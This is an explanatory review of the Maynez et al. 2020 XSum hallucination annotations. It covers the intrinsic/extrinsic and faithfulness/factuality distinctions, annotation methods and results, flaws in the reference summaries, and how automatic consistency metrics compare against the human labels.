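# The Maynez et al. XSum hallucination annotations and the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

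## The XSum task and the 2020 definitions of hallucination

In research on text generation, hallucination means output that is unsupported either by the document the model was given or by facts about the world. Maynez, Narayan and two colleagues at Google Research (2020) started from the first sense in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained annotators read 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries generated by machines and one written by a BBC journalist, and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. They also classified each marked stretch as intrinsic or extrinsic, terms that have since spread well beyond news summaries.

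For every source, including the BBC journalists, more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. The journalists' rate is this high because of how the dataset was built and what the researchers counted as a hallucination, not because the journalists invented facts that often.

### An article without its first sentence

An extractive summarizer builds a summary from sentences or passages copied out of a document. Sentences copied whole rarely misstate the document's details. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences and can get things wrong. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) noted that neural abstractive systems "are liable to reproduce factual details inaccurately".

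Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum ("extreme summarization") dataset so that extraction, or copying sentences from the article, would fail. They collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opened with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author, which a script could find by its label in the web page's code. This sentence, about 23 words on average, became the reference summary, the human-written text that systems learn to imitate and that their output is automatically scored against. The rest of the article, about 431 words on average, became the input document. They assigned 204,045 of the pairs to training, 11,332 to validation and 11,334 to testing.

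This is an easy way to get many professionally written summaries, but it removes some facts from the documents. Journalists tend to put the full name, place and date in the opening sentence and don't always repeat them later. Narayan and colleagues reported that 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article, against 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 23% for the New York Times, and they took this as a sign of abstraction. Some of the new words do reflect abstraction, but counting them does not distinguish a reworded fact from a fact that the document lacks. Training maximizes the probability of each word in the reference summaries, so it repeatedly trains a system to state things that its input does not contain.

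Maynez and colleagues knew about this mismatch and chose XSum anyway, for three reasons. One-sentence summaries are easier to annotate than the longer ones in other datasets. The task requires real abstraction, which makes it a better test of whether abstractive systems stay true to their source. They also argued that if hallucination is a problem in XSum, it must be a problem in longer summaries too, because those are harder to write. This last argument is shaky because XSum has its own source of hallucination, the missing first sentence, so its rates may not hold for datasets whose reference summaries stay closer to their articles.

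Four summarizers, all trained on XSum, supplied the machine summaries:

- PTGEN, the "pointer-generator" of See and colleagues, is a recurrent network that can either copy a word from the article or generate one from its vocabulary.
- TCONVS2S, which Narayan and colleagues introduced together with XSum, is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics.
- TRANS2S is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and it started from random weights, so all it learned came from XSum.
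- BERTS2S has the same design but started from the weights of BERT, a model that Google had already trained on a large body of general text.

The two Transformers come from *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks* (Rothe, Narayan and Severyn, 2019), as does a fifth system, GPT-TUNED, a GPT model further trained on XSum. Maynez and colleagues show GPT-TUNED's output in their worked example but dropped it before the human evaluation because it did worst on the automatic scores. All of these systems date from 2017 to 2020 and are far smaller than current models.

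### A false sentence with a good score

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced what became the usual automatic score for summaries. The score counts the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts adjacent pairs. Papers usually report each as an F1 score, which combines the share of the machine summary that matches with the share of the human summary that matches.

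Neither count depends on whether the summary is true. Maynez and colleagues illustrate this with the 2015 BBC article *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*. Its introductory sentence, which serves as the reference summary, says that Zac Goldsmith "will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". PTGEN's summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". It gets Goldsmith's first name and party wrong, and he had won a primary, not the mayoralty.

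This sentence has a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7. The reference summary has 16 words and PTGEN's has 19. Ignoring word endings, they share eight: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the", "London", "elect", "mayor" and "conservative". The F1 score is therefore 2 × 8 / (16 + 19), or 45.7%. BERTS2S, the best of the systems, averaged 38.4 over the 500 articles. The ROUGE-2 score of PTGEN's sentence is only 6.1, because "has been" is the only pair of adjacent words it shares with the reference.

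ROUGE ranked the best summary first in this example. BERTS2S produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is accurate and has a ROUGE-1 score of 66.7. But a summary can score high on ROUGE and still be wrong on every important point.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

To catch such errors, Maynez and colleagues compared each summary with the article instead of with the reference summary. They call a summary hallucinated if it has at least one span of one or more words, w<sub>i</sub> … w<sub>i+j</sub>, that the input document does not support. (The paper prints the condition j ≥ i, which would exclude a lone third word such as "Nigel"; j ≥ 0 fits their examples.) Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The definition does not depend on the summary's quality or, at this stage, on whether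 it is true.

An intrinsic hallucination uses material from the document but misrepresents it. For example, TRANS2S generated "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but it describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Nothing in it indicates that Khan is a former mayor. Similarly, TCONVS2S generated "Former London mayoral candidate" for Goldsmith, who had only just become a candidate. Maynez et al. object to both phrases because the article does not confirm them, so an intrinsic hallucination in the 2020 sense need not directly contradict the source.

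Maynez and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination in two ways that do not quite match. One definition covers generations that "ignore the source material altogether", and the other covers generations that add information a reader could not directly infer from the document. The second fits their examples better. "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name is not in the article, although the surname that PTGEN attached to it is. The name probably came from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time. The article mentions UKIP, and several years of BBC news in the training data would have contained "UKIP leader Nigel" many times.

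That guess agrees with the cause that Maynez et al. suspected for extrinsic hallucinations. The decoder is the part of the network that writes the summary. They expected it to behave like an open-ended language model, continuing with whatever usually comes next, if it gets too little information from the document and its training does not account for the mismatch between articles and reference summaries. For intrinsic hallucinations, they suspected a poor internal representation of the document, one that captures the right pieces but not how they relate. The labels record where the material in a span came from, so the causes have to be inferred.

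The year "2016" appears in both GPT-TUNED's summary and the journalist's own. Maynez and colleagues class it as extrinsic in both because the input document does not contain it, although it is correct. The article mentions that Johnson "will step down next year" and that he had returned to Parliament in May, so a reader who knows that this was May 2015 could infer the year. Whether the article supports "2016" therefore depends on how much background knowledge the reader is allowed to use.

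Because of cases like this, the authors distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if the article supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. "2016" is factual but not faithful, and "former London mayor" is neither. Intrinsic hallucinations can also be factual. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has added something correct. A summary can also be faithful but false, because articles can be wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that repeated this would be faithful but false, while one that called water odorless would be true but unfaithful.

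A summary can include a true detail and still not be factual as a whole. GPT-TUNED's summary gave the correct year, but in a sentence about a nonexistent Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", who wanted to be Labour's candidate.

### Are true additions errors?

Maynez and colleagues considered the journalist's "2016" a hallucination but not a fault. They wrote that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are factual" given the document and the relevant background knowledge, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. They argued that people who summarize in their own words draw on what they know, and that this often helps readers. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience reflects an understanding of that audience. Accepting factual hallucinations also let them test whether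 pretrained systems could use background knowledge.

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, took the opposite position. Their benchmark pools eleven datasets, including this one, and they count a text as consistent only if its source supports it, whether or not it is correct. They argue that this makes the task better defined, because judging truth in the real world "is subjective and depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs" of the person judging. They also use "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms, which can confuse readers of the 2020 paper.

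The strict rule, which checks a summary only against its article, is easier to defend than the reason given for it. Facts such as the year of a mayoral election don't depend on anyone's values. The 2020 annotators, who could consult Wikipedia and Google Search, also agreed more closely on whether a hallucinated summary was true (a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which words lacked support (0.67 to 0.73). A better reason for the rule is that checking a summary against one article is a bounded task, unlike checking it against the world. The rule also penalized few true summaries in 2020, since roughly nine in ten of the machine-generated summaries with hallucinations were false.

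Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much hallucinated content was correct and could give readers useful background. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not entail it but the document and outside knowledge together do. In their example, a summary says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters, while the article says only that he wore a green jacket. Averaged over the models, about 9% of the sentences in their sample were Out-Dependent, while GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. At these rates, whether Out-Dependent sentences count as hallucinations can now matter as much as the errors themselves.

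The choice of which unsupported content to count as hallucination can also change how models rank. Bao and colleagues labelled unsupported but welcome content "benign" in a set of deliberately difficult summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when they counted only unwanted hallucinations, and tied for seventh when they added the benign and doubtful ones. Their annotators agreed poorly on what was benign. This gives Honovich and colleagues some support of a different kind, because people may agree that an addition is true and still differ on whether they want it.

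Several recent benchmarks use the strict definition. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) counts any unsupported claim in a summary as a hallucination, even if it is correct. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does much the same, but its prompts tell the model to use only the document, so an outside fact also breaks an instruction. A later version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), tests world knowledge separately, and models with similar scores on one test can differ widely on the other. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on staying within a document and 30.6% on recalling facts, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4%.

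Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) offer the newest support for the tolerant view in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They argue that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, while models more often make things up. Their evidence for the unfairness is narrower than their argument. They compared human summaries with those of five models on five datasets, and source-only checking put the human summaries below the models' average on just one, a set of science news. Checking against outside sources removed the deficit. That dataset was also the only one whose prompt invited the writer to explain technical terms; the other four prompts forbade outside information. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on what the instructions allow. The systems of 2020 had no instructions and learned by imitating XSum's reference summaries,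 which were full of additions.

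## How the annotators worked and what they found

Maynez and colleagues wanted to measure how many such additions the references contained and how many the systems had learned to make. Judging all of XSum's test set would have cost too much, so they drew 500 articles from it at random. Each article had five summaries, and three annotators judged each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs.

### Two annotation tasks

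The researchers trained annotators fluent in English and put them through two pilot rounds, on articles left out of the study. In the first task, an annotator saw an article and one summary, highlighted every stretch of the summary that the article did not support, and labelled each stretch intrinsic or extrinsic. Annotators had strict instructions to ignore the summary's quality. They marked repetition and incoherence separately, without seeing the article, and found much less of either than of unsupported text. All three annotators marked the same word as incoherent in 9.5% of BERTS2S's summaries and 20.3% of PTGEN's.

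For the second task, the researchers excluded the reference summaries, which they presumed to be factual, and the system summaries judged faithful in the first task, leaving 1,869 system summaries. Three annotators used the article and the web to judge whether each summary as a whole was true or false. A summary was false if it contradicted the article, and true only if the annotator found evidence for everything in it.

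The judgments are public in two files. *XSum Hallucination Annotations*, a data card on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, describes each file's columns. The faithfulness file has 11,185 rows. A typical row holds one span that one annotator marked, with the article's number, the system, the summary, the span's start, end and type, and an anonymous worker ID. The factuality file has 5,597 rows, each with one annotator's verdict on one summary. Three verdicts on each of 1,869 summaries would make 5,607 rows, so ten are missing.

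Some rows in the faithfulness file have no hallucination type. The file has 784 more rows than the 10,401 marked spans reported in the paper's appendix, and these extra rows are probably the cases in which an annotator found nothing to mark. If so, annotators found no hallucinations in only 784 of 7,500 judgments, or about one in ten.

The Hugging Face dataset card labels the annotations "crowdsourced" and leaves "Who are the annotators?" unanswered, but Maynez and colleagues write that the annotators were trained specifically for the study. Their account is the better source because they ran the study. The files contain only three worker IDs, which could represent three people or three slots filled by a larger group. The number of annotators matters when interpreting the agreement scores, because a few people who trained together can make the same mistakes.

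The scores are values of Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, averaged over all items. P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if annotators picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

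In the first task, each word was an item labelled faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Kappa was 0.67 for TRANS2S and BERTS2S, 0.70 for PTGEN, 0.71 for the references and 0.73 for TCONVS2S, all "substantial" agreement on the usual scale. These values need some caution because the marked spans averaged between six and eight and a half words, and neighbouring words in a span are not separate decisions.

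In the second task, kappa was 0.88 for BERTS2S and 0.91 for the other three systems. These values are very high when one label is so much more common than the other. Two annotators who each call nine summaries in ten false would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so a kappa of 0.88 requires them to agree on nearly 98% of summaries.

### Journalists and machines compared

The table gives the percentage of summaries in each category. The last column adds the hallucinated summaries that all three annotators judged true.

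| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not judged |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |

The first two columns add up to more than the third because some summaries have both types. (With 500 summaries per source, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2. The hallucination figures fit 498, so two articles apparently dropped out.)

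BERTS2S, the best system by this measure, hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, compared with 76.9% for the journalists it was trained to imitate. The systems and the journalists differed more in the type of hallucination. The journalists had the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination, adding information that the article lacked, but by far the lowest rate of intrinsic hallucination, misrepresenting what the article contained. The systems added information about as often as the journalists did, but their intrinsic rates were 17% to 20%, compared with 7.4% for the journalists. Maynez and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot be the only cause of hallucination. The intrinsic rates support this conclusion, since the systems could not have reached their higher rates just by copying the journalists' summaries.

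PTGEN, the system that can copy words from the source document, had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations and the most with intrinsic ones. A system can still combine copied words into a sentence that misstates the document.

The researchers also conclude that pretraining makes summaries more faithful. The best comparison is between TRANS2S and BERTS2S, which share a design but differ in their starting weights. BERTS2S hallucinated in 6.2 percentage points fewer summaries. But the paper reports no significant difference between any two systems on intrinsic hallucination, and on extrinsic hallucination only between PTGEN and TCONVS2S. There is stronger evidence that pretraining makes summaries more often true. 34.7% of BERTS2S's summaries were either faithful or factual, against 27.3% for PTGEN, the runner-up, and 25.3% for TRANS2S. The hallucinated spans that annotators marked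 were also shorter for BERTS2S, averaging 6.1 words against 8.5 for PTGEN.

### Three ways to count a hallucinated summary

All these percentages depend on a strict rule. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Suppose that an article reports some arrests without giving the place, the number or the day, and that the summary reads "Police in Leeds arrested two men on Monday". The verdict then depends on who marked what, and on the rule:

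| Annotator A marks | Annotator B marks | Annotator C marks | Same word from all three | Majority of annotators | Any annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Leeds | in Leeds | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Leeds | two | Monday | faithful | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Leeds | Leeds | nothing | faithful | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Leeds | nothing | nothing | faithful | faithful | hallucinated |

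All three annotators found the summary in the second row unfaithful, but the published rule still counts it as faithful. If two annotators call "Leeds" extrinsic and the third calls it intrinsic, the summary belongs in neither of the first two columns of the results. The paper does not say whether it would count under "either".

Across all five sources, about 23% of summaries were faithful under the published rule. The *TRUE* benchmark labels the same 2,500 summaries by majority vote and counts only 10.2% as consistent. If two annotators left a summary unmarked, no word in it can have marks from all three, so the 10.2% must all fall within the 23%. More than half of the summaries counted as faithful under the published rule therefore had marks from at least two annotators.

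For the second task, the researchers sent 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries for a truth check, although the published rates imply that only about 1,530 were hallucinated. They must have used a looser rule to select these summaries, which they describe only as "marked with at least one intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination". A single mark from one annotator would fit both that description and the number. If that was the rule, no annotator marked a hallucination in the other 131 system summaries (6.6%).

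The headline figure of more than 70% of summaries containing hallucinations is therefore conservative, and one overly strict annotator could not have inflated it. A separate group of annotators also produced a result closer to the majority figure. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three crowd workers judge the same four systems' summaries of 250 XSum articles. By majority vote, 92% of the summaries had at least one error, and even for BERTS2S the figure was 83%. Their count includes sentences too ungrammatical to make sense, which the 2020 annotators treated separately.

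### How many of the additions were false?

Maynez and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The figures in their appendix support this for the four systems pooled, where about 6.4% of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were true, but BERTS2S, the best system, falls just short. Of its summaries, 64.1% had an extrinsic hallucination and 6.6% had one but were still true, so 10.3% of those with extrinsic hallucinations were true and 89.7% were erroneous. The true share was 7.0% for TCONVS2S, 5.0% for TRANS2S and 3.5% for PTGEN.

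Annotators judged whole summaries, which is a bigger problem than the missing 0.3 points. All three had to agree before a summary counted as true. A summary that correctly added a town but got a number wrong counted as false, so the statistics did not include the correct addition. True additions that were hard to verify were probably undercounted too, because a summary needed evidence for everything in it and local news is not always well documented online. Putting the journalists' summaries through the same task would have shown how often annotators rejected true additions, but the researchers left them out.

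Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 XSum summaries by BART, a newer pretrained system, and judged each one separately. The articles supported 1,921 of them, 55 were intrinsic hallucinations, and 862 were extrinsic. Of the extrinsic ones, 441 were true and 421 were false. In a summary about an abandoned chameleon, BART correctly added that the park was in Cardiff, when the article named the park but not the city. In another summary, it wrote that a siege in Sydney had taken place at the "Waverley cafe", a name that was wrong and did not appear in the article.

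The two studies differ in at least three ways that may explain why one found a true share of 51% and the other found 6% or 10%. The 51% is for BART, a stronger system than the four from 2020. Two of the BART paper's authors and three graduate students did its labelling, with a kappa of 0.81, while the 2020 study used annotators trained by Google. The BART study also judged entities, which are much easier to get right than whole sentences. If a summary makes two independent additions and each has an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. A summary can also name everyone correctly and still be wrong about what they did, which a count of entities would miss. Nobody has run both methods on the same summaries, so we don't know how much of the gap each difference explains.

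The 2020 spans cannot settle it either. Cao and colleagues tried to convert them into entity labels and found that "the entire generated summary is often labeled as a hallucinated span" when the summary misses the article's meaning. In the sample row shown on Hugging Face, BERTS2S generated a sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy taking a one-shot lead into a final round. The annotator marked all 113 characters as a single extrinsic hallucination, although McIlroy's name may well have been in the article. A span like this means that the sentence as a whole lacks support, but some of its words may still be supported.

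The two groups also disagree about where the true additions came from. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to the large body of text used to pretrain BERTS2S. Cao and colleagues compared two models, one trained on XSum and the other on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, and found many true additions to which only the XSum model gave a high probability. The names in these additions also appeared more often in similar XSum training articles. Much of the knowledge may therefore have come from other BBC stories. Those stories cannot be the whole explanation, because TRANS2S was trained on them too and was right less often than BERTS2S.

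### Do longer summaries have the same problem?

The researchers had inferred from XSum that systems must also hallucinate in longer summaries. The obvious test is CNN/DailyMail, a dataset whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights of news articles, about three sentences each.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found errors in only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries they examined. Most of these errors were intrinsic and typically arose when a system compressed or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. The samples were small (50 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum), and the two authors agreed on what counted as an error only 74% of the time.

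Pagnoni and colleagues used a larger sample and found errors in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries. Some of the difference between 43% and 14% comes from the systems tested, since two older ones made errors in 62% and 74% of their summaries and BART in 27%. Their most useful comparison is the pointer-generator, because they tested that design on both datasets. It made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and in more than 96% of its XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail it copies long passages, often whole sentences, which does not work on XSum.

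Hallucination occurred in longer summaries, as Maynez and colleagues expected, but at a much lower rate. Summary length was a poor predictor of how much a system would hallucinate, and a better one was how closely the reference summaries kept to their articles.

### Reference summaries as training data

Researchers have therefore criticized XSum's references themselves. *FEQA* (2020), which proposed a metric based on question answering, cites an article that mentions only "Ms Wood", while the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of Plaid Cymru. These details help a reader, but a system trained on the example learns to add first names and offices to surnames even when it lacks the information to do so correctly. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, object that the reference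 sentences were "never meant to be a real summary", so nothing required them to stay within the article. In their view, systems that train on such introductions and highlights learn to pitch a story instead of summarizing it.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak et al., 2023) provides the most direct evidence that the references do harm. Crowd workers rated XSum's references faithful 37% of the time, against 84% for CNN/DailyMail's. OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model scored 97% on XSum when given only an instruction. When the researchers added five XSum articles and their references to the prompt as examples, its score fell to 77%, although its summaries became more coherent. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail lowered its score on that dataset only from 99% to 98%. The model was the same, so the examples must account for the drop on XSum. Two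 systems fully trained on XSum scored 57% and 58%.

Training experiments by Cao and colleagues gave consistent results. They split the XSum training pairs into about 50,000 whose references named only entities found in the article and about 150,000 whose references included entities not found there. As they added more of the second group to BART's training data, fewer of the entities in its summaries were factual according to their own automatic classifier, while its ROUGE score rose. The rise in ROUGE is to be expected when the references used for scoring contain the same sort of additions.

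There are two main remedies for training summaries that contain unsupported words. Goyal and Durrett kept every training pair but had BART ignore the words that their detector flagged as unsupported. They had trained the detector on 2,000 of the summaries annotated in 2020. Human ratings of factuality rose from 37.4% to 46.5%, so the average summary was still more likely to fail than pass. Guo and colleagues doubt that ignoring isolated words suits a Transformer, which reads every word in context, and prefer to delete the whole pair. Others had already filtered XSum with a classifier trained on 500 of the 2020 annotations, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, uses a filtered version of XSum.

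XL-Sum, a newer BBC dataset, has some of the same problems. It uses an article's bold text as the summary instead of its first line, but reviewers still found information that the article did not support in 37% of the English summaries they checked. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, report that every system they tested on XL-Sum, from a simple sentence extractor to GPT-3.5, was more consistent with the articles than the references were. Some researchers now use XSum's articles without its references. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), four small language models wrote new summaries of articles from XSum and two other datasets, and GPT-4o marked the inconsistent spans, a task people did by hand in 2020.

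## Which automatic metrics matched the labels, and their reuse as XSumFaith

Marking unsupported words by hand takes three people a lot of reading, so Maynez and colleagues looked for an automatic score that would agree with their annotators. They tested ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a summary with the one the journalist wrote. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their BERT representations, so a synonym can count as a match. They also tested two scores that compare the summary with the article. One of these, the entailment score, agreed with the annotators far better than the rest, but only moderately.

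### Entailment and question answering

One text entails another if the first cannot be true without the second being true as well. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-Large, a bigger version of the model behind BERTS2S, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They then gave this classifier the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and used its estimated probability of entailment as the summary's score. (One passage of the paper has the summary entailing the article. That can't be the intended test, because a one-sentence summary leaves most of the article out.)

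The classifier was trained on single sentences but applied to whole articles, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. Its predictions were rough. It classified 41.8% of BERTS2S's summaries as entailed, while the annotators found 26.9% faithful, and it classified 20% of the journalists' own summaries as contradicting their articles.

The question-answering score assumes that an article can answer any question that a faithful summary answers. The researchers used one model to pick out possible answers in a summary, a second to write a question for each, and a third to answer the questions from the article alone. All three were BERT-Base models trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The third model got only 19% to 23% of the questions right, depending on who or what wrote the summaries.

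The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the same items. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

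Entailment's correlation of 0.431 is better than it looks. The paper does not specify how the human verdicts entered the calculation, but if they were yes or no, most summaries were tied and no metric could have reached a correlation of 1. With 23% of summaries faithful, a perfect metric would have reached √(3 × 0.23 × 0.77), or about 0.73. The lower correlations with factuality are unsurprising, since none of these metrics uses facts from outside the article and the reference summary.

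The question-answering result did surprise the researchers. Even a count of repeated words correlated better with faithfulness (0.064). They suggested three causes, which may compound each other:

- The question writer had trained on human text and now had to work from machine-generated summaries.
- Given a hallucinated summary, it tended to put the hallucination into the question.
- Matching answers are weak evidence of faithfulness when the summary is a single, highly compressed sentence.

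In one of the paper's examples, PTGEN wrote that Leeds United "fought back from 2-0 down" to beat Huddersfield in the first round of a cup. The annotators had marked part of this sentence as hallucinated, but the generated question was which team Leeds had beaten in that round. The article gave the right answer, Huddersfield, so the summary passed. The small number of questions may also have mattered. The models generated 3,704 questions for 2,500 summaries, about one and a half each, so most summaries could get only a handful of different scores.

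### Choosing the most faithful of four summaries

If entailment tracks faithfulness, a system could use entailment scores to choose which summary to output. Maynez and colleagues tested this without new annotation, because they already had human labels for four system summaries of each article. For each article, they selected the summary with the highest probability of entailment according to the classifier, and 31.5% of the selected summaries were faithful. Always using BERTS2S's summary would have yielded 26.9%, or about 23 fewer faithful summaries over the 500 articles.

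ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93. Some loss was unavoidable because three of the four candidates came from systems with much lower ROUGE scores. Picking at random would have given a ROUGE-1 of about 33 and a faithful summary about 23% of the time.

The researchers then trained the classifier further on their own annotations, labeling faithful summaries as entailment and all others as neutral, and tested it on articles or summaries held out from training. The summaries it selected were faithful 31.7% of the time, hardly more than before, but ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.31.

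Maynez et al. also warned that the entailment score is easy to game. It does not use a reference summary, and an article always entails its own first sentence, so a system that always copied that sentence would score almost perfectly without summarizing anything. They therefore recommended reporting entailment together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. This works well on XSum because the dataset's design makes copied sentences score badly on ROUGE.

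Researchers still select summaries in this way. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), a selection rule built on one factuality metric, FENICE, raised the average score on another, FIZZ, from 16.91 to 27.79 on XSum. This gain is larger than the one in 2020, but it was measured with an automatic metric, while the 2020 gain was in human judgments.

### From marked spans to one label per summary

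In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) turned the annotations into a test for error detectors. They merged intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into a single label, "inconsistent", on the grounds that most of the added information was false. They named the resulting dataset XSumFaith and combined it with five others. The 1,250 even-numbered summaries became the validation set and the 1,250 odd-numbered ones the test set. 10.2% of the summaries count as consistent, the same share as under *TRUE*'s majority vote.

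With so few consistent summaries, plain accuracy is misleading. A detector that labelled everything inconsistent would be right about 90% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy:

BAcc = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP is the number of consistent summaries the detector accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of inconsistent summaries it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The detector that rejects everything now gets 50%, the same as guessing. But half of every score depends on only about 128 consistent summaries in the test set, so a few of them can noticeably change the result.

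Laban and colleagues argued that entailment classifiers had done badly at this task because they were trained on sentences but applied to documents. They therefore paired each article sentence with each summary sentence and ran the classifier on every pair. SummaC-ZS takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these. SummaC-Conv sorts all the probabilities for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses learned weights to turn the counts into a score.

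*TRUE* uses the same annotations under the name MNBM, after Maynez, Narayan, Bohnet and McDonald, and reports ROC AUC instead. This is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing again gives 50, but ROC AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off between the two labels.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, Laban and colleagues | ROC AUC, *TRUE* |
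|---|---|---|
| Entailment from the whole article, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 57.5 | – |
| Entailment from the whole article, T5-11B trained on ANLI | – | 77.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 58.4 | 71.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 66.4 | – |
| Named-entity overlap | 63.3 | – |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Q² (question answering) | – | 68.7 |
| Shared words with the article (token F1) | – | 46.2 |

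SummaC-Conv was the best of the methods Laban and colleagues tested on XSumFaith, but its score of 66.4 was well below the 81.7 it got on SummEval, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The runner-up, named-entity overlap, checks whether the summary names a person, place or organization that the article does not. It does well on XSumFaith because so many XSum hallucinations are names missing from the article.

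### How well the 2020 ranking holds up

Entailment ranks first in the *TRUE* results, as it did in 2020, but the two experiments measured word overlap differently. Maynez and colleagues compared each summary with the reference summary, while token F1 in *TRUE* compares it with the article. Token F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Even if all 23 words of a summary appear in a 431-word article, the score is only about 10%, and it depends heavily on the article's length. The 46.2 is therefore a fair result for token F1 but is weak evidence about ROUGE.

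Question-answering metrics later did much better than their near-zero correlation in 2020 suggested. Q² uses T5-11B, a far larger model than the BERT-Base used in 2020, and compares answers by entailment instead of requiring them to match. The poor 2020 result was therefore probably due to the implementation, not the approach.

The evidence on entailment is mixed. The method in the table's first row is the closest to the 2020 method, and it scored lower than a check of names. The training data seems to matter a great deal. Averaged over their six datasets, Laban and colleagues' whole-document entailment score rose from 56.4 to 72.1 when the classifier was also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims built from Wikipedia revisions. T5-11B, trained on deliberately difficult examples, scored higher than SummaC-ZS on this dataset even though it processed each article whole. Splitting articles into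 sentences is therefore not the only way to improve entailment scores, and it has a drawback on XSum, where one summary sentence often combines facts from several parts of the article.

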